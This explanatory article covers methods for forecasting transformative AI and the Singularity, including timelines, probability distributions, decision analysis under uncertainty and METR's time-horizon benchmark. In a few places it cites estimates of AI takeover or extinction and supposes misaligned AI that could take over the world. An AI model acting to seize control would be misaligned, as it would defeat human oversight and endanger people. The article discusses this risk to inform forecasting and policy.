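# Forecasting AI-Driven Transformation with Data, Models and Probability Distributions

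## The Singularity and the vocabulary of forecasting

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition, brought about by machine intelligence, that would end the present human condition. People have forecast it for more than sixty years, mostly in essays that tell one story or name one date. Since about 2008, a handful of research groups have instead collected data on computing and AI, built models whose assumptions others can inspect and change, and assigned a probability to each possible result. Some of these groups prefer the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

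### Good, Vinge and the intelligence explosion

Most of these forecasts rest on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his date but hardly weakens the feedback argument, since that argument doesn't depend on when the first machine arrives.

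In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach a singularity in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used the word in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own bibliography. Ten years later he wrote the essay that made it famous, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In it he remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge the essence was superhuman intelligence, which might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he expected the event within thirty years mainly because hardware was improving steadily. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty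 years ended in 2023, and the interval has a few years left. He did not say how surprised he would be, so a reader cannot tell whether he left 1% or 20% of the probability outside the interval.

### Three meanings of one word

By 2010 "Singularity" had so many senses that some critics wanted to drop it. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), counted nine. One of them, the point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, runs nearly opposite to the popular idea. Another, progress that becomes infinite in finite time, has few if any defenders, yet it has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Sandberg found three main groupings among the nine:

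- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Prediction horizon: change becomes so rapid, or minds so far above the human level, that people today cannot foresee what follows.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, which leads to superintelligence.

Writers often mix the three ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this in an essay on the blog of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI (2007), arguing that the ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's curve of computer improvement to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong prediction horizon, which rules out any such forecast. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because faster minds would push progress off the old curve.

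Historical series of population, economic output or inventions can help test whether change is accelerating, because that claim is about a process already under way. Sandberg judged that such data can probably neither support nor dispute the other two ideas, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. In one of the simple models he describes, machine intelligence rises steadily from a very low level and attracts little notice until it passes through the narrow human range. The historical record before that moment therefore looks much the same whether or not an explosion lies ahead. A prediction horizon is even harder to test, because it concerns what forecasters can know. The evidence on accelerating change can also be thin. For example, one formula for the great turning points of human thought, which converges on the year 2053, rests on five data points.

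Sandberg also noted that hardly anyone had modelled how an intelligence explosion would unfold, and thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field. Much of the modelling since then has addressed it using measurements of AI systems and of the research that produces them. His verdict on long historical series does not settle what these data can show. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) also distinguishes explosions by what they require. The first type needs only better AI software, the second also needs better chip designs, and the third needs faster chip production as well.

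### Date, speed and outcome

A forecast of the Singularity can cover its timing, speed or outcome. Predicting one does not settle the others. For example, a person can expect the first machine of the kind Good described to arrive late in the century and still think the change will take months once it begins.

A forecast of the date is usually called a timeline. A forecast of speed concerns the takeoff, the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, treats the two separately. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. Those figures would not change if coding automation arrived ten years later than he expected.

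Opinions about the outcome differed from the beginning. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early (quoted on organism.earth's page of quotations from Good), while Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result. More recently, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reported an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, gave about 50% for superintelligence by 2029 and about 70% for a catastrophe such as human extinction on the present course. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano likened the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The 70% and the coin flip are estimates of different quantities, because they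 concern different events under different conditions. Christiano hopes that people will do better than building as fast as they can.

Forecast dates are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed AI down, the milestones would come later, but that wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

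### The choice of milestone

Even a forecast that gives only a date must specify an event, and the candidate events differ widely. One is the Automated Coder, AI that can replace the whole coding staff of an AI company. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also describes this milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. That seems easier to meet, since a company might make that choice and still be worse off without its engineers. In the update, Kokotajlo's central estimate for the Automated Coder was the middle of 2028, and Lifland's was the middle of 2030. Both made a separate forecast for AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

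High-level machine intelligence is a more demanding standard, which surveys of AI researchers define roughly as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2023 survey reported by the AI Futures Project, the central answer was 2047 under one definition of general AI, high-level machine intelligence, and 2116 under another, the automation of every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is as informative about how people answer questions as it is about AI.

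Faster growth of the world economy is a third kind of event. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, found that machine intelligence could shorten the economy's doubling time from roughly six years in the industrial era to months. An Automated Coder might exist for some time before economic output grows faster, because factories, power stations and laws change more slowly than software.

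The confusion persists among people who follow the subject daily. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Forecasters still revised their dates, and Kokotajlo now expects "the intelligence explosion" in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than even chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and complains in passing that people are talking about different things.

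### Probability, from a belief to a curve

The probabilities in these forecasts are subjective, because there are no past Singularities from which to calculate a frequency. Each probability measures how strongly a person believes something given the evidence they have, so someone who says 30% should regard a bet at those odds as fair. Subjective probabilities can still be checked over many forecasts. If a person's forecasts are well calibrated, the events to which they gave 30% will happen about 30% of the time.

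A single percentage can give the probability of one claim, but forecasting an unknown date requires a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value so that the total is 1. An invented example shows how a model produces one. Suppose an AI system can work alone for a certain length of time before it makes a serious mistake, and a forecaster wants to know when it will be able to work alone for a whole research project. She thinks this length of time must double 4, 8 or 16 times, and gives those values probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. She thinks each doubling may take half a year, one year or two years, and gives those values 30%, 50% and 20%. The number of doublings and the time per doubling are the model's parameters, the numbers it takes as given. The model multiplies them to get the number of years until the system can complete the project.

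There are nine possible pairs. Four doublings at half a year each take two years, and the chance of that pair is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Four doublings at a year each (25%) and eight at half a year each (9%) both take four years, so the chance of four years is 34%. The chances of the other durations are calculated the same way.

| Years from now | Chance that it happens then | Chance that it has happened by then |
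|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 34% | 49% |
| 8 | 31% | 80% |
| 16 | 16% | 96% |
| 32 | 4% | 100% |

The last column is the cumulative curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which is the probability that the arrival time T is no later than t. The median is the first date at which the curve reaches 50%. Here it is year 8, because the curve is just below 50% at year 4. The 10th and 90th percentiles, defined the same way, are years 2 and 16. The mode, or most likely single date, is year 4. The 4% at year 32 is the tail. A tail is heavy when extreme values have a substantial share of the probability.

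Confusing the mode with the median has led readers to misread forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI, and many readers took its title as a prediction of the date. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode) and that their medians were somewhat later.

Nine pairs can be worked out by hand, but a realistic model has a dozen or more parameters, each with a continuous range of values, so nobody can list every combination. Modellers instead use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, runs the model, records the date, and repeats. For quantities whose estimates may be off by powers of ten, they often use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. In 10,000 runs of the invented model,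 about 1,500 would end at year 2 and about 3,400 at year 4, and the share of runs that had ended by each year would trace the cumulative curve. The table assumes that the two parameters are independent. If a high number of doublings tends to go with slow doublings, more of the probability moves out to years 2 and 32.

If the forecaster adds a 10% chance that progress stops for good before the milestone, every entry in the last column shrinks by a tenth. The curve reaches 72% at year 8 and never rises above 90%. Her median stays at year 8, but her 90th percentile moves from year 16 to year 32.

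Published forecasts follow much the same pattern. In December 2025 Lifland's model put the median for coding automation in late 2030 and the 90th percentile in 2062. After he allowed for possible errors and omissions in the model, the median moved to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085. Forecasters call such an adjusted final view "all-things-considered". His 10th percentile was mid-2027, so his distribution extends much further after the median than before it. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a colleague of Lifland's, reviewed a model curve that gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought it too confident and, according to the AI Futures Project, lowered the two probabilities to 60% and 80%.

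One can read such a curve in either direction, to find the probability by a given year or the year that matches a given probability. A person with a settled distribution would give consistent answers to both questions. In the 2023 survey, the dates researchers gave differed greatly depending on how the question was asked, which suggests that many of them had no settled distribution to report.

### Who has done the modelling

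The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up this kind of modelling in 2008. Users of its web application, The Uncertain Future, entered their beliefs as probability distributions. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented the application at a conference the following summer in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. The Institute's purpose was AI safety, and people still disagree about whether such an organisation should spend its effort on forecasting. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about dates since 2016. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed for transformative AI, and later Tom Davidson's model of takeoff. Epoch AI has collected data on the computing power behind AI systems since 2022 and has built an economic model of automation called GATE. The Forecasting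 Research Institute, which also dates from 2022, puts questions about AI to panels of experts and of forecasters with strong records. Since 2025, METR has tracked the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a combined model of timelines and takeoff in December 2025, and has revised its forecasts several times since.

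## Why a single story or a single date is not enough

### The argument of 2009

In 2009, Rayhawk and colleagues presented The Uncertain Future and argued for replacing stories with probability distributions. They started from other analysts' claims that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI this century and that its impact would at least match that of human language or the industrial revolution. They argued that if there is more than a negligible probability that both claims are true, it is worth using the best available tools to work out how policies adopted soon would affect the outcome.

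Futurists had mostly used two tools, the scenario written by one expert and the extrapolated trend. Scenarios are hard to use when many factors affect the outcome. The date of human-level AI may depend on how long computer chips keep improving, how much computation it takes to model a brain, whether a nuclear war or other disaster interrupts research, and whether intelligence enhancement speeds up science. Over several decades, these factors can affect one another in unexpected ways. Covering the plausible combinations would take a great many scenarios, but the best-known futurists concentrated on one.

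A trend line needs fewer assumptions than a single story, but it can break when the conditions that produced it change. That possibility doesn't tell us how often trends break. Moore's law, the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years, had held from 1965 to 2007, according to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A forecaster can sensibly keep the trend and assign a probability to its ending in any given year, which is roughly what The Uncertain Future application asked its users to do.

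### Vivid scenarios and the conjunction fallacy

The remaining premise is that even experts put too much confidence in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. Rayhawk and colleagues took it from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people obey the conjunction rule, one of the simplest laws of probability. Under this rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens.

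In the best-known test, 142 students read a sketch of Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then chose which was more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, yet 85% of the students chose it.

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman ran another test with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric means of their answers were 0.14% and 0.47%, respectively. Adding an invasion made the breakdown look more than three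 times as likely, apparently because it supplied a cause. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter question to mean "a suspension without an invasion".

These results show that professional forecasters make this error, but they don't measure how large it is for stories about AI. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error and warned that the results don't indicate how common it is. They thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using a scenario as the main way to judge how probable something is.

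In another experiment, they asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher percentage. When other students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. It fell to 25% when the questions asked for a number out of 100 men, and to 11% with both changes. These results give some support for having people estimate the parts of a forecast separately, as The Uncertain Future did.

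### How much probability the main storyline holds

Rayhawk and colleagues reported that for many users of the application, the "mainline" sequence of events had a probability below 50% by their own estimates. This is hard to avoid when a story combines several uncertain events. In the invented model of how long an AI system can work alone, the most likely number of doublings and the most likely pace each had a probability of 50%, so the story that combines them had a probability of 25%. If there is also an 80% chance that no war or other disaster interrupts the work, the probability that everything goes as expected falls to 20%. With five independent variables, each with a 70% chance of taking its expected value, the probability that all five do is 17%.

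The expected story can still be more probable than any other single story, so it is worth writing down. But a planner who prepares only for that story ignores four fifths of the probability. Rayhawk and colleagues thought this usually happens in policymaking, where people neglect the broad category of "everything else".

This calculation assumes that the five variables are independent. If one hidden cause, such as the general pace of science, moved all five together, the probability of the main story could be as high as 70%. The Uncertain Future treated a user's uncertainties as independent, while acknowledging that some of them probably weren't.

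### What a decision needs from a forecast

A date without a probability distribution has a similar defect. Suppose two forecasters both put the median for transformative AI at 2040, but one gives a 2% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and the other gives 20%. A government can spend $1 billion on emergency preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if the technology arrived by the end of 2030, but would be useless otherwise.

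| | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2040 | 2040 |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | 2% | 20% |
| Expected damage prevented | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected gain after the cost | −$0.6 billion | $3 billion |
| Chance of arrival after 2057 | 10% | 30% |

The preparations are worth buying if the probability of early arrival exceeds their cost divided by the damage they would prevent, which here is 1/20, or 5%. The broad forecast puts that probability above 5% and the other puts it below, so a minister who has heard only "2040" cannot tell whether the preparations are worth buying. The last row assumes that both curves are log-normal, counting years from 2026. Under that assumption, the broad forecast also gives three times as much probability to a very late arrival, so it strengthens the case for thirty-year projects as well as for emergency measures.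 The median alone would be enough for a decision that depended only on whether AI arrives before 2040.

The Uncertain Future's FAQ advises against raising the 2% just to be on the safe side about early arrival, because it holds that caution should guide actions rather than beliefs. If an early arrival would do more harm than the government supposed, the figure to adjust is the $20 billion.

### Ord's broad timelines

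In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord restated the case for a broad distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks most people are mistaken to choose between short and long timelines. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone who holds a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that any expert outside that range sees the matter more clearly. This reason holds only to the extent that the experts are forecasting the same event and nobody can tell which of them forecasts best. Some of the disagreement arises because they are forecasting different milestones.

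Ord's other reason is that many of the experts have broad distributions, including those known for predicting early dates. His example is Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and some time after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome with about a one-in-three chance.

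Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He is forecasting AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it had goals its makers did not intend). Tversky and Kahneman described a good forecast as a compromise between a point estimate, which is sure to be wrong, and an interval so wide that it tells people very little. Ord's interval is wide, but he can still use his distribution to estimate the value of a project such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise have been.

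He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against an early arrival. But people who already work on making the transition go well may now be betting on an early arrival instead of just hedging against it. He thinks they undervalue work that takes five or more years to produce results, such as founding a research field, and too readily tailor their plans to today's companies and politicians. By 2035, different companies may be in the lead, and China may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips.

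A published reply accepts the broad distribution but still concludes that most people should concentrate on early arrival. Its author puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. On these odds, a book that became worthless at that milestone would keep only half its expected value, though the milestone comes before the one Ord forecasts. The author also thinks that effort goes further in the early cases because few people are working on them, the world will have changed less, the danger is greater, and work aimed at early arrival remains fairly useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

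Ord accepts that neglect can sometimes outweigh the chance of finishing too late, so the two disagree mainly about the size of these effects. They agree on the method, which is to multiply the probability of each arrival period by what a project would achieve in that case.

### Probabilities without frequencies

An obvious objection to such forecasts is that a probability like 20% is meaningless when there are no frequencies behind it. The Uncertain Future argues that people can hardly avoid having probabilities, even if they refuse to state them. Someone crossing a road looks left and right for cars but doesn't look up for falling anvils. She behaves as though cars were more probable, even though she has no statistics on anvils.

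If probabilities are treated as betting odds, a 20% chance of an event makes $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. "Dutch book" theorems show that a person whose betting rates break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome.

Suppose one forecaster held both Istanbul group averages, 0.47% for an invasion with a suspension of relations and 0.14% for a suspension. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 47 cents that pays $100 if both events happen, and buys from her a ticket for 14 cents that pays $100 if relations are suspended. She is down 33 cents. If both events happen, she collects $100 and pays out $100. If relations are suspended without an invasion, she pays out $100 and collects nothing. If relations are not suspended, neither ticket pays. She loses at least 33 cents in every case.

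The theorems require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. Someone who gives a 90% chance to superintelligence by next Tuesday and 10% to its absence meets that requirement, so a bookmaker can't sell him a set of bets that loses whatever happens. He will still lose money by betting on superintelligence at those odds. Betting odds therefore give the probabilities a meaning, but they don't show that the probabilities are accurate.

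The FAQ only partly answers that. It argues that people can rank colonies on Mars as more likely than colonies on Neptune, so they must have some information from trends, analogies and theory. It also warns that people who make up probabilities tend to be overconfident and drift towards any number they have recently seen, including the application's default settings. Entering a belief as a curve does not remove the bias that Rayhawk and colleagues found in stories.

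### Vinge's horizon

Forecasters can still estimate when superhuman minds will arrive, because their arrival comes before the prediction horizon. Vinge himself gave a range of years for that arrival. The Uncertain Future also kept to events before the horizon. According to its FAQ, each run ended when AI arrived, when a catastrophe struck or when the simulation reached 2070, so the results did not depend on anything that might happen after AI.

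The objection is stronger against forecasts of what follows the milestone. A takeoff model describes research done partly by machines that may be better at it than any person, and a forecast of the outcome has to cover what such machines would do. Forecasters can still assign a probability to a broad result such as human extinction, but they have to reason from general claims about motives and power because nobody can work out the individual steps. If AI takes over research gradually, forecasts will also become less reliable some time before the milestone.

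### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record.

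They think all three methods fail here. An insurer can look up accidents among similar drivers, but past animal extinctions are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. For asteroids, astronomers can combine physics with thousands of recorded small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but AI has no comparable theory. Personal judgements vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%.

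A forecaster's record does not help much either, because exaggerating very small risks hardly changes the score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a common scoring rule. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events, most of them not rare. If both forecast the same rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, a rough calculation gives about a thousand forecasts, which is still far more than anyone has for events resembling extinction.

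They also argue that it is illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open AI models would be such a restriction. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate can seem to justify drastic measures. The Uncertain Future's FAQ says that someone who estimates 5% when the truth is one in a million will probably be all right. That may be true of a private person, but a government that acts on the 5% can do a great deal of harm for no benefit.

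In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of numerical probabilities. She points out that people who refuse to give a probability use words like "negligible" instead, and readers take these to mean very different things. She also describes Metaculus's combined forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published confident and contradictory articles. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting, but it doesn't answer the objection, because *AI as Normal Technology* already accepts that forecasters can do well on geopolitical questions.

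Her better point is that Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on unstated probabilities. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Aryeh Englander similarly argued in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this objection and put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. Someone who thinks the state must also justify leaving people exposed to danger will not accept this principle about government.

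Their objection is strong against basing a restrictive law on one published extinction percentage, but much weaker against forecasts of dates. They support forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores or economic effects, though they warn that people often define these badly. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

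### Imprecise probabilities and robust decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates. One formal method for doing so, imprecise probability, replaces a single number with a lower and an upper one, so a person who cannot choose between the two forecasts in the table can say "between 2% and 20%". Tversky and Kahneman note that the conjunction rule still holds for upper and lower probabilities. Sometimes the interval is enough to decide whether to buy a programme. One that breaks even at 1% is worth buying anywhere in the range, and one that breaks even at 30% is not. The $1 billion programme breaks even at 5%, which is inside the interval, so the government needs another rule to choose.

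Robert Lempert of RAND, a US policy research organisation, argues in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They run a computer model thousands or millions of times under different assumptions to find the conditions under which the policy fails, then look for a policy that does acceptably well across the range. Lempert describes how a regional transport plan for Sacramento, which had to improve mobility while meeting strict greenhouse gas targets, was tested in this way. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) proposes asking which actions today can best bring about a desirable future.

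In the invented example, suppose the government could buy a smaller programme that costs $0.1 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage. Its expected gain is $0.1 billion under the narrow forecast and $1.9 billion under the broad one. This gain is positive throughout the range, whereas the larger programme has an expected loss of $0.6 billion under the narrow forecast. Under the broad forecast, however, the larger programme's expected gain is $1.1 billion higher than the smaller one's. To choose between the programmes, the government has to judge how plausible the broad forecast is, which is again a judgement of probability, though a rougher one.

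Analysts make the same judgement earlier, when they decide which futures to test. Almost any policy fails in some imaginable world. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a post, recommends these methods for AI policy. In a discussion of the post, an advocate of the methods admitted that the choice of futures can be arbitrary and thought that including wildly unrealistic worst cases would do harm. Analysts who leave those cases out are treating them as too improbable to matter.

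Robust decision making therefore makes a single agreed distribution less necessary, but it still requires explicit models, because stress tests are run on them. Little large-scale work of this kind has been done for AI. According to *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* (2026), most existing AI scenarios are still much more illustrative than comprehensive.

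## The data the models run on

### Computing power and algorithms

Most recent models of AI progress start from effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Computing power is easier to estimate than algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI estimates it by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. If a company discloses how many weights its model has (the numbers that training adjusts) and how many tokens (word fragments) it was trained on, the count is about six times the product of the two. Otherwise, Epoch estimates the count from the hardware and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

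The leading companies rarely disclose these details, so outsiders have to infer them. If the chips in the example ran at 30% of peak speed, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵. The difference is small in a model where compute grows by several powers of ten. Epoch AI also estimates the power capacity of large AI data centres, partly from satellite images. Capacity limits how many chips a site can run, but it doesn't show how the owner divides them among training, experiments and paying customers. In METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa assumes that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which he considers consistent with Epoch AI's near-term estimates.

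Algorithmic efficiency is much less certain because nobody observes it directly. If algorithms became five times as efficient in a year, last year's methods would need five times as much compute to match this year's results. Testing this at full scale would mean paying for an enormous training run with obsolete methods, so researchers instead fit curves to existing models or compare old and new methods in small runs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper from Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year.

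The disagreement is partly about what to count. Better training data and longer reasoning before an answer can also raise a model's score, and researchers differ on whether these are algorithmic gains. Estimates also depend on the scale of the comparison, because some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Kwa assumes a 5-fold gain per year, but he describes his parameter values as educated guesses taken from other models and from asking around. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a 5-fold gain makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes 2.7 years. With a 1.8-fold gain, it takes 4.5 years.

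### How METR measures a time horizon

Effective compute is an input, so forecasters also need to measure what AI systems can do with it. Many use the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, working as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. It estimates the length when it has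 no reliable human time.

An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Each attempt either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which it calculates separately for each AI model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which p is 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The formula gives it an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

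METR gives similar tasks less weight, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It also checks that task length predicts success. When β is 0.6, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if this factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the AI models.

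The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents usually finish faster, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Success rates also vary among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project. An employee who knows the code could often finish sooner, so a two-hour task in METR's suite may correspond to much less than two hours of that person's ordinary work.

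### Errors near the ceiling

The suite has become too easy for the best models. Only 31 of its tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of those. None takes more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success curve falls to 50%, and for a strong model, most of the tasks in the data are much shorter than that.

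This has an odd consequence. METR (2026) tested in March what would happen if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallow curve takes longer to fall to 50%. The same review estimated how much other choices affect the 50% horizons of Opus 4.6 and other recent models:

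| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
| Draw a different set of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |

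These effects overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the error. But most of them lower the horizon, which suggests that the published figures for the strongest models are more likely too high than too low.

Earlier that month, METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on large values of β that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, was 4.8 hours on the old suite, 5.3 hours on the new one, and about 4.9 hours in the data file as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported it in October 2026. The last estimate has a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so all three are compatible.

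A forecast can magnify such a correction. Suppose the best model a year ago had a horizon of 1 hour and today's best has one of 8 hours, so the horizon doubles every 4 months. At that pace, a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, is 32 months away. If a correction lowers today's value by 20% and leaves the older one unchanged, the doubling time rises to 4.5 months and the wait to 37 months. Only about one of the five extra months comes from the lower starting point, and the rest come from the slower trend.

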